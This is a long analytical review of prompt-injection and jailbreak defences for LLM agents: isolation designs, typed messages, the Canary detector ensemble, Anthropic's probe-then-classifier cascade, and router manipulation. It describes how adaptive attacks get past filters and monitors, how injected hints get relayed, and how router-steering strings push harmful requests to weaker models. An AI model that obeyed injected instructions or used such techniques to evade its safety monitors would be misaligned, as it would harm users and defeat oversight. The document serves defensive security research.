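| Jacob and colleagues | Calendar, GPT-4o | Typed answers | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Jacob and colleagues | 180 bugs, GPT-5.2 | Typed answers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |
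| Hu and colleagues | 232 bugs, GPT-5.2 | No communication | 61.2% → 0% | 97.0% → 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | 232 bugs, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 95.0% → 95.0% | 10.0% → 3.3% |
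| Hu and colleagues | DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 96.7% → 93.3% | 26.7% → 3.3% |

The effect of a narrow channel on performance is clearest in the bug-fixing results. The agent fixed nothing without communication, kept about two thirds of its original success rate with typed answers, and lost nothing with short hints. The two groups used different selections from the same benchmark, so their losses can be compared more reliably than their scores. Jacob and colleagues attribute their loss to the role of natural-language context in real bug reports. They also needed considerable testing to choose the record's format.

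Some of the other figures need qualifying. Jacob and colleagues added the shopping site's reviews themselves, and the tasks specify a product by its attributes and price. An agent may not need the reviews to find the product, so the unchanged utility is weak evidence that scores can replace the text. The low utility figure for CaMeL comes from a test by the developers of a competing design, who cut CaMeL's retries from ten to three to save computation. They say the originally reported figure was about 35%. Twin Agent's result on AgentDojo fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, but gains on the other tasks offset this drop in the overall result.

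Jacob and colleagues tested one fixed injection per agent and adapted none to the defence. The bug-fixing agent's injection, for instance, asked it to create a file called `pipipi.py`. An attack success rate of 0% mostly confirms that the types keep such sentences out. The rate doesn't count false answers, which they acknowledge but treat as a separate problem. A hijacked reader could send the bug-fixing agent to the wrong lines, and a hijacked judge could choose the worst of the three fixes.

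The calendar agent may have another gap. The attacker's description enters the calendar unread, but the planner is allowed to read the calendar, so the text could reach it when it schedules another meeting, unless the system still treats that entry as untrusted. The tests don't cover this case.

Hu and colleagues adapted an attack to their defence. They had a model refine malicious hints against the Safe Agent for up to 100 rounds. They repeated this ten times for each of two goals, which were to write a secret code to a file and to delete a file. None of the 20 resulting hints worked in a single step. They then combined these hints with the copy-and-paste request and ran the whole task. Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 runs, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 runs (4.7%).

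When Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 runs five times each, no attack succeeded, and they attribute the defense's original failures to chance. But if every attempt had an independent 4.7% probability of success, an attacker who filed 15 bug reports would have about an even chance of at least one success. The length limit applies to each hint separately. They didn't test an attack that changes its hints as the task proceeds, because it would have cost too much, and they claim no formal guarantee. At the 100-character limit, Twin Agent costs about twice as much per bug as the undefended agent.

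### The OpenClaw test

Several of these designs change the number of models and the format of their messages together, which makes it hard to tell which change stops the attacks. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested the two separately. Their platform was OpenClaw, the agent that the compromised Cline release installed. They took 22,899 distinct attack emails from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to hijack an email assistant, and sent them to a single agent running on gpt-5-mini. The agent resisted all but 649, or 2.83%. Cheng and Tsao then ran those 649 attacks against three defences:

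- With JSON formatting alone, a single agent put its summary into named fields but kept its email-sending tool. 92 attacks succeeded, or 14.18%.
- With isolation alone, one agent read the mail and another held the sending tool. Two attacks succeeded, or 0.31%.
- With both, no attack succeeded.

Isolation clearly accounts for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that formatting adds anything once the agents are separate. The comparison with the undefended agent is less reliable, because its 100% failure rate results from how Cheng and Tsao selected the attacks. A model's responses vary, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second try without any defence, but Cheng and Tsao report no such rerun.

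The reader's JSON messages also left room for free text, since the fields for the email summary and the list of action items could both hold sentences. Injected content appeared in 63.7% of the summaries. A software check looked for suspicious text but blocked nothing, so that Cheng and Tsao could measure how much leaked. The second agent therefore often read something the attacker had written but didn't act on it. Cheng and Tsao think the summary removed the persuasive framing around the instructions.

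That explanation is plausible for attacks written against other systems. But Cheng and Tsao didn't test any attacks designed to survive summarising, and the copy-and-paste result from Twin Agent suggests that an attacker could tell the reader to pass on the text word for word. Their evidence therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the defence holds no matter how convincing an attack is. They also didn't measure utility.

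### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

No benchmark can show that every possible attack fails. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, looks for proofs instead, which requires a definition of security for agents that are supposed to disclose information. A rule that forbids all disclosure would reject a calendar assistant that answers anyone's meeting request, because the assistant reveals the user's availability to strangers by design.

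Dongol therefore compares each agent with a reference agent. The reference agent runs the same fixed plan under the same software controls, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. An agent leaks if an attacker can send the same content in two runs that differ only in the user's secrets and observe different results. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an injection lets the attacker tell two secrets apart, some input to the reference agent would also let the attacker tell them apart.

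Suppose a stranger's email contains only the injected instruction "send your calendar", and the assistant obeys. Dongol counts this as secure, because a genuine meeting request would have led to the same calendar being sent. If another email also requests a password-reset code and the assistant sends it, the assistant is insecure, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

The definition covers only leaks, so an injection that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything is out of scope. A controller that blocks every action is relatively secure, although it makes the agent useless. The definition also doesn't measure how much an injection reveals at once. If the reference agent lets a stranger guess a secret and reports whether the guess is right, an agent still counts as relatively secure when an injection makes it reveal the whole secret, because for any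 two secrets, some guess would tell them apart. Dongol gives a stricter version that excludes this case.

Dongol applies the definition to 25 small example agents, with proofs checked by the program Isabelle/HOL. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on conditions such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. Most of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attack in the example.

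More generally, any plan is relatively secure if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the controller permanently removes every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes only one call, whose timing doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. If the controller removes the tools later, an injection can use them until then. Marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it fails whatever marking is used, because Dongol allows for a worst-case model that ignores the marks.

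Three of the examples use the Dual LLM pattern. In the simplest, the plan gives the reader the user's private notes and a stranger's email, has the reader write a reply, and sends that reply to the stranger. A hijacked reader can quote the notes in its reply, and it needs no tools to do this because the plan sends the message.

Labels like those in CaMeL stop that leak. The reader had the notes when it wrote the reply, so the reply is labelled private and the controller refuses to send it. This version is secure whatever the reader does, unless the stranger can see the contents of refused requests, for example in an error message. However, it also blocks every honest reply.

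In the last example, the plan asks the reader a question and sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so the label check allows either message. A hijacked reader can base its answer on the notes, and the stranger then learns one bit about them. If the agent answers many emails, the stranger could learn much more. The labels record which data went into a message but not which data the agent's choice to send it depended on. According to Dongol, the property Fides enforces has the same gap. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values by the conditions they depend on and should close this channel, but Dongol leaves it for future work.

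## Can cheap models screen input well enough to protect a capable one?

Typed answers and labels control what the planner reads, but a developer has to build the agent around them. A gate is easier to add because it sits in front of an existing agent, which still reads whole documents and uses its tools. The protection depends on how often the gate lets an attack through. A gate has to check everything that arrives, so designers would like to run it on cheap models.

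### How Canary decides

Canary starts from a harm policy, which defines harm for a particular task, describes the input and gives the detectors guidance. Developers can swap one policy for another without changing the rest of the system. In the software change described earlier, a prompt-injection policy would classify the note to automated reviewers as harmful because it is meant to dictate their conclusion. With a malicious-package policy, the detectors would examine the installation script, however the documentation describes it.

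An input then goes through up to four steps:

1. An optional pre-check looks for obvious attacks and can block them at once. GitHub Next found that text-matching rules were too brittle and raised too many false alarms, so it is experimenting with a small trained classifier.
2. Three detectors, each running on a different model, read the input. They have no tools and can return only "harmful" or "harmless".
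3. A coordinator checks that the votes are valid and counts them. Two matching votes out of three decide the result.
4. If neither verdict gets two valid votes, the coordinator blocks the input. The operator can then quarantine it or send it to a person.

The detectors are language models reading hostile text, so an attacker can try to hijack them too. A hijacked detector can't send an email or pass instructions to the agent, but it can vote "harmless", and two such votes are enough to let the text through.

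### The test on 590 inputs

GitHub Next tested Canary in June 2026 on 295 harmful and 295 harmless inputs. Of these, 400 were changes to Python packages, half of them malicious and taken from a collection kept by the security company DataDog. The other 190 were agent conversations. Half contained a prompt injection from a public competition, and the harmless half were the same conversations with the injection removed.

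| Detectors | Missed attacks | False alarms | Tokens used | Billing multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 3 (1.0%) | 0 | 18.79 million | 27x |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | 4 (1.4%) | 0 | 31.27 million | 12.33x |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 mini | 4 (1.4%) | 3 (1.0%) | 29.89 million | 6.66x |

The multipliers are the rates GitHub Copilot applied to each model at the time. The best ensemble came to less than half of Opus's multiplier, despite using about two thirds more tokens. GitHub Next warns that these rates reflect billing policy, so an ensemble won't always be cheaper.

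This ensemble also isn't especially cheap. Both ensembles in the table include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which comes from the upper end of Google's range, and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed only 0.33 of the 12.33 units. The test therefore doesn't show that three small models could screen input well enough.

The difference between three misses and four is too small to rank the setups. With 4 misses in 295, the true miss rate on attacks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.4%. Zero false alarms in 295 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, if a company received 10,000 harmless invoices a day, the gate would wrongly block about 100 of them, and if the company also received ten attacks a day, most of what the gate blocked would be legitimate.

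Voting apparently helped less than it could have. If each detector missed 1% of attacks independently of the others, at least two would miss the same attack only about once in 3,400 attacks. The ensemble missed about one in 74. Either the detectors individually miss around 7% of attacks, or they tend to miss the same ones. GitHub Next doesn't publish the cheap detectors' individual miss rates and lists tracking correlated failures as future work.

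The choice of attacks is a more serious limitation. Only 95 of the 295 harmful inputs were prompt injections, and the results don't show how many of the four misses were among them. If all four were, the miss rate for injections was 4.2%. These 95 were also unusually weak. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) published them because they had worked on Qwen, Alibaba's open model, but on none of the closed models in the competition. The stronger attacks went only to AI companies and government institutes. Canary's detectors are all closed models, and one of them, Haiku 4.5, was in the competition. The test therefore mostly shows that closed models can recognise injections that closed models tend to ignore. GitHub Next reports no test in which an attacker adapted to the gate.

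### What happens when the attacker tries again

At the observed miss rate of 1.36%, an attacker with 50 independent tries has about a 50% chance of getting at least one input past the gate (1 − (1 − 0.0136)⁵⁰). With 100 tries, the chance is about 75%.

The tries probably aren't independent, though, because a detector that blocks an email today will usually block the same email tomorrow. The 1.36% could mean that every attack has a small chance of getting through, or that a few kinds of attack nearly always get through and the rest almost never do. In the second case, repeating a blocked kind of attack would gain little, but an attacker who found a kind that works could reuse it.

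There are no published figures for repeated attacks on Canary, but there are some for models that read injections directly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures for two newer models from Anthropic's documentation. The last column shows what the results would have been if the tries were independent.

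| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

In every row, repeated tries helped the attacker less than they would have if each try had the same independent chance of success. We would expect this if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all targets can't be broken and each try against the other half succeeds 2.72% of the time. The average is still 1.36% per try, but after 50 tries at each target the attacker has broken only 37% of them, instead of the 50% expected if all targets were equally hard.

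So the simple formula probably overstates what an attacker gains by repeating attempts of the same average quality, but it can understate the threat from an attacker who learns from each failure. Repetition is a serious problem either way, since an attack on Opus 4.5 was about 13 times as likely to succeed within 100 attempts as on the first.

The gate also doesn't limit the damage from an attack it misses. A reader design limits what a hijacked reader can pass on, but Canary passes the whole original input to a model that may have powerful tools. After a miss, the system is no safer than it would be without a gate, and it may be less safe if developers trusted the gate enough to give the agent more tools.

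### Attacks designed for the filter

The strongest evidence against relying on gates comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Willison discussed alongside Meta's Rule of Two. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by the user to make the model break its own rules). They argue that developers usually test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or with automated attacks that ignore how the defence works. A real attacker can study the defence and keep trying.

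Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program proposes candidate attacks, scores how close each came to success, and uses the most promising to produce the next batch. For the injection filters, one language model wrote the candidates and another helped score them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, the benchmark Microsoft used to test Fides. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

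| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions that emphasise the real task or discourage harmful answers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
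| Tests that depend on something hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% and up to 95% |

The defences were tested in different ways, so their figures can't be used to rank them. Data Sentinel's figure, for example, measures how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task. The contrast with the original evaluations is clearer. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

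The filter results are the most relevant to Canary. Nasr and colleagues placed each filter in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a filter, the model completed 74% of legitimate tasks, and the adaptive attack succeeded in every scenario. PIGuard reduced the attack's success rate to 71%, but the agent then completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks. With PromptGuard, the agent completed 72%, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. The filters did slow the attacker down. A successful search typically took 13 queries without a filter and 46 with PIGuard.

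Many of the successful injections looked like routine workplace instructions and contained no obvious attempt to override the user. Such injections are hard for any filter to catch, however capable, if it doesn't know what the user asked for. An instruction to record a payment in a certain file could be company policy or an attack. A filter that blocked all such instructions would also block much ordinary correspondence.

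There are two good objections to applying these results to Canary. The automated attacker had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, and someone who emails an invoice to a company usually has neither. The filters were also much weaker than Canary's detectors. Apart from Model Armor, whose design is proprietary, they were small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. PromptGuard, for example, has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A large general-purpose model should be better at recognising an injection in unfamiliar wording.

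The human results weaken the first objection. Participants could watch what the agent did but didn't know whether they faced a defence, or which one. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual's success rate was 75%. These people still had far more feedback than an attacker who sends an email and waits, so the results better indicate what a determined attacker could find in a copy of the system than what will happen to a typical inbox.

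The second objection remains open, because nobody has published an adaptive attack on an ensemble like Canary's. Nasr and colleagues write that combining several filters didn't solve the problem in their tests. They still consider filters a useful part of a broader defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks. They left out designs such as CaMeL that fix the plan in advance, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios.

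Developers have since made considerable progress against prompt injection through training. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Willison (2026) agrees that training appears to make attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, and notes that 6,000 failed attempts in one challenge don't rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. Opus 5's result is also hard to compare with those of other companies' models. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta for models current in spring 2026, and found that only Anthropic's showed how success rates rise over repeated attempts.

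### Are small models easier to fool?

If small models were much easier to fool than large ones, a gate built from them would be the weakest part of the system. The competition that supplied Canary's injections offers the broadest comparison between models. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Each participant wrote text for one place in a prepared conversation, such as the body of an email or a file in a code repository. An attempt succeeded if the text made the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from the user in its final answer. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they needed, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

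Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against every model, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the most capable models in the competition. Models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge tended to have slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

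Gray Swan, which organised the competition, concludes that a model's family predicts its vulnerability far better than its capability does. Dziemian and colleagues point out that this agrees with *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition with 22 models. Size seems to matter more within a family. The table lists each developer's models from less to more capable, though the order of GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra is uncertain.

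| Test | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Public competition, per attempt | Haiku 4.5: 1.3%; Sonnet 4.5: 1.0%; Opus 4.5: 0.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Luna: 43.9%; Terra: 30.4%; Sol: 20.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Sonnet 5: 5.9%; Opus 5: 2.0%; Mythos 5: 2.6% |
| Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | Sonnet 5: 0.93%; Opus 5: 3.70%; Mythos 5: 29.7% |

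The competition figures come from Dziemian and colleagues, and the benchmark figures come from the passage that Schneier quotes. The last row comes from the system card (the safety report published with a new model) for Anthropic's Opus 5, and it reverses the usual order. Sonnet 5, the smallest of the three models, was the hardest to hijack in the browser, and the much larger Mythos 5 was by far the easiest. In the benchmark, Mythos 5 was more than twice as robust as Sonnet 5. A developer therefore can't infer how robust a model will be in a particular setting from its size, or even from its result on another test.

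The competition also doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models, including Sonnet and Opus, but left it on for Haiku. They tested Kimi K2 both ways and found it somewhat more robust with reasoning, so Haiku may have had an advantage and the true gap within the Claude family could be larger. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, although each model faced a similar number of people.

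The choice of developer matters more than any of these differences within a family. Attackers succeeded against Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the competition, less than a sixth as often as against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cheap model from a family with good training can therefore be a safer reader than an expensive one from another.

### Obeying an injection and failing to detect one

All of these figures measure how often a model obeys an injection, but a gate needs a model that detects injections. A model can ignore an injection because it is following the user's request, without identifying the text as an attack, and would then be a poor detector. A model that is easy to hijack when it has tools and a long task might still identify the same text reliably if it only has to look for manipulation. Canary's detectors only have to do that, but they don't see the user's request, which can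 be the only thing that distinguishes an attack from a legitimate instruction.

There is much less evidence on how detection depends on model size. In Canary's test, replacing GPT-5.4 mini with the older GPT-5 mini left the number of misses at four and added three false alarms. But this changed only one of three voting models, and the other two votes may have hidden a real difference. An adequate test would run small and large models from one family, each on its own, against attackers who adapt to that model, and compare misses at the same false-alarm rate.

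In the competition, attacks that worked on strong models tended to work on weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them against every model. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time.

If a gate missed 1.36% of attacks, the agent behind it obeyed 0.5% of those it read, and the two failures were independent, only about one attack in 15,000 would succeed. But an attack good enough to hijack a strong agent may well hijack weaker detectors too. In that case the gate would mostly stop attacks that the agent would have resisted anyway. Canary's test can't show how often this happens, because its injections exclude any known to work on a closed model.

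### A fast check that escalates

Running three language models on every input is expensive, and most inputs are harmless. A cascade saves money by giving everything a quick check and sending only suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate classifier. The best-documented production example is Anthropic's. It screens for jailbreaks by users who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but does not screen for prompt injections.

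*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get around this system by scattering a harmful request across a long text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they looked for a first stage that needed less.

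The first stage of the final design is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The model already produces these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

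Suppose the Haiku-based classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In an earlier cascade, a first classifier about a third the size checked everything and escalated about 10% of traffic, for an average of 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43 units. The first stage accounted for about three quarters of that. The probe reduces the first stage's compute to nearly zero and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth as much. This matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. With a newer classifier and a more efficient pipeline as well, the final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier they started from.

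The first stage, a probe, can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system ran in the background and flagged only 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. The published rate for the original version was 0.38%.

Anthropic also paid people to attack each version. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The costs are relative to Anthropic's implementation of the original design.

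| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system had the lowest rate, but the numbers are too small to be conclusive. At the single classifier's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about two vulnerabilities, and at the original's rate about four. It is safer to conclude that the cascade became far cheaper to run with no sign of becoming weaker. Unlike Canary's results, these come from people who spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the final system.

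Cunningham and colleagues also compared detectors on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and nearly as well as the one built on Haiku. Its scores were less correlated with the Haiku-based classifier's than the smaller classifier's were, and pairing it with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers did. A detector that works from different information may therefore add more than another language model reading the same text. Canary gets its diversity only from using models by different developers.

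Companies that buy access to a model can't copy this design directly, because a probe needs the model's internal activations. The design also doesn't keep the attacker's text away from the capable model, which has to read the input before the probe can score it. This is acceptable for a chatbot, since the system can stop the answer partway through. An agent would have to wait for the probe's score before each tool call.

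A cascade also can't catch anything its first stage lets through, since the second classifier never sees it. Canary's pre-check avoids this because it can only block, so an attack it misses still goes to all three detectors. However, every harmless input does too, so the pre-check saves very little when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is an attack, even a perfect pre-check would avoid only 0.1% of the detector calls. To save as much as Anthropic's cascade does, Canary would have to let the pre-check approve inputs on its own, and an attacker would then only have to fool the pre-check, the cheapest component.

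## Can an attacker choose which tier handles a request?

In Anthropic's cascade against jailbreaks, a low-compute first stage selects which exchanges a better classifier will check. A router similarly selects which model handles the request itself, so anyone who can influence the router can influence that choice.

### How a router decides

Most routers in the research choose between two models. A scoring function S estimates how difficult a request x is, and the operator sets a threshold τ:

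- If S(x) < τ, the cheap model answers.
- If S(x) ≥ τ, the capable model answers.

The score can also estimate how risky a request is, or how likely the capable model is to give the better answer. Raising τ sends more requests to the cheap model, which saves money but causes more mistakes.

Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices. The capable model costs 2 cents per invoice and the cheap one costs 0.1 cents. Sending every invoice to the capable model costs $20. If the router sends 700 to the cheap model, the total is 700 × $0.001 + 300 × $0.02 = $6.70. If the cheap model misreads 4% of those 700 and the capable model would have misread 1%, routing adds 28 − 7 = 21 errors.

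In a cascade, the cheap model always answers first. A decision module, usually another small language model, then reads the request and the answer and decides whether to accept the answer or send the request to the capable model. In the example, the cheap model processes all 1,000 invoices and the capable model also processes 300 of them. This costs $1 + $6 = $7, plus the cost of the decision module.

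Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, derive how much higher a cascade's error rate is than that of its most capable model. With two stages, the increase is the share of requests that the cheap model keeps, multiplied by the difference between the two models' error rates on those requests. In the invoice example, that is 0.7 × (4% − 1%) = 2.1%, which is the same 21 invoices. An attacker can increase either factor. Sun and colleagues conclude that a cascade is generally more vulnerable than its most capable model. That assumes the capable model does better on the requests the cheap one keeps, which may not always be true. In one of their setups, the cascade was 78% accurate before any attack, while the capable model alone was 76% accurate.

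Some routers choose between agents instead. Salesforce's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models* describes HyperClassifier, which assigns one of up to 200 labels to each request that the company's customer-service and employee agents receive, then passes the request to the matching subagent. Salesforce fine-tuned it from an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. The company says HyperClassifier takes about 26 milliseconds, compared with 1,446 for a general frontier model, though a table in the same article lists about 50. Salesforce also says accuracy on safety topics rose from 95% to 99%. It reports no test of the classifier against an attacker.

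HyperClassifier receives the user's message but not the customer records behind the request, so it can't reveal those records. But choosing a subagent can mean choosing a set of tools. If the billing subagent can issue refunds and the others can't, an attacker who gets a message labelled "billing" has reached the refund tool.

### Pushing requests up to the capable model

A router has to read the attacker's text, and it has to be much cheaper to run than the models behind it or it would use up the savings, so it is usually a small classifier. A customer who pays a low flat price might push requests to the capable model to get its answers. Someone else might do it to run up the operator's bill, which in the invoice example would rise from $6.70 to $20.

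In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) attacked four open-source routers, each set to send about half of all requests to the capable model. One compared each request with past requests, one used a BERT classifier, and one used matrix factorisation, which compares learned numerical profiles of models and requests. The fourth was a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers used an automated search to find short, mostly meaningless strings that raised a router's score, then added the same string to every request.

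Depending on the router and the type of question, 73% to 100% of the requests that would have gone to the cheap model went to the capable model instead. No requests moved from the capable model to the cheap one. The answers were mostly as good as before or better, because the odd text that changed the router's choice rarely made the capable model's answers worse.

The search used the target router's own scores, which an outsider may not have. Strings optimised for one router and used on another moved between 16% and 82% of multiple-choice questions. Shafran and colleagues also tried them on three commercial services:

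- On Unify, 79% to 91% of the cheap model's requests moved up, and the bill rose by a factor of about 1.7.
- On NotDiamond, only 15% to 21% moved up, but the service already sent 82% of ordinary requests to the capable model.
- On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 strings sent every request to GPT-4o, which raised the cost of the test from $0.03 to $0.25.

These services have probably changed since the tests, but the results are still good evidence that an attacker can manipulate a router without seeing inside it.

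### Pushing requests down to a weaker model

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the capable model and Mixtral 8x7B as the cheap one. The table shows how often requests changed models when the attacker could see the router's scores. For the harmful prompts, the attacker is a user looking for a model that refuses less often.

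| Router | Maths problems pushed up | Maths problems pushed down | Harmful prompts pushed down | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 23.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 42.8% → 73.4% |
| Similarity to past requests | 89.6% | 71.4% | 44.8% | 45.2% → 58.9% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 85.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 40.4% → 39.5% |

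Pushing maths problems up to the more capable model was easier on every router. Zhang and colleagues think this is because added text, especially unusual words, makes a request look more complex. On the Llama router, plain-language additions written without access to the router worked better for pushing requests down to the less capable model. They moved 35.8% of the harmful prompts and raised the share of harmful answers to 50.8%.

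The starting values in the last column are also worrying, because the combined system gave harmful answers to more than 40% of these prompts before anyone attacked the router. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% and Mixtral to 76%, and the routers sent half the prompts to each model. Adding a router to GPT-4o increased the rate of harmful answers on these prompts more than any attack in the table did.

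Zhang and colleagues also cite a news report about GPT-5, which has a built-in router. An attacker reportedly got the router to send a harmful request to a cheaper, less secure model by asking for a quick reply.

If the sender of an invoice can influence the router, they can also try to steer the invoice to whichever model is easier to hijack through prompt injection, which isn't always the cheap one. None of these router experiments used an agent with tools, and Shafran and colleagues leave attacks through third-party content to future work. Combining rerouting with injection is therefore plausible but untested in this research.

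### Forcing a cascade to escalate

To control a cascade, an attacker has to influence both the cheap model's answer and whether the decision module accepts it. Sun and colleagues built an attack that adds text aimed at each in turn, and tested it on 33 cascades. In one test on news headlines, an attack aimed at accuracy reduced it from 78% to 23%, and also cut the cost by almost half because the cascade accepted the cheap model's wrong answers. An attack aimed at cost raised it by 67%, with accuracy at 63%. The largest cost increase in any test was 149%.

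Constant escalation can make a cascade more expensive than no cascade. In the invoice example, it would raise the bill from $7 to $21, because the company would pay for both models on every request. An attacker who sends enough requests could also slow the service for everyone else.

In the main test, the attackers could inspect the whole system. Sun and colleagues then used the same added text on cascades of commercial models that they couldn't inspect. Accuracy fell by 15.5 to 19.5 percentage points, compared with only 3 to 7.5 points for the capable model alone. Most of the loss therefore came from the cascade. They write that this attack also increased costs, but their figures show that costs fell by 15% to 45%.

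### Defending the router

Filters that look for strange text can catch altered requests, but attackers can adapt to evade them. Shafran and colleagues tested a filter that measures how unpredictable a request is to a small language model. For one router, it caught 97% of altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When they changed their search for attack strings to favour natural-looking text, the same filter caught none, and the new strings still moved 51% to 100% of requests to a higher tier. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the most effective filter stopped about 80% of attacks but also affected 46% of harmless inputs.

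Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called RerouteGuard, a trained detector that compares each request with known normal ones. They report that it caught all existing rerouting attacks, with an average false-alarm rate below 2.5%. As with the injection filters, an attacker who studies the detector may evade it more often.

The operator also has to decide what to do with a flagged request. Shafran and colleagues mention sending it to the cheap model as one option. This defeats an attacker who wants to run up the operator's bill but helps one who wants the weaker model to handle the request.

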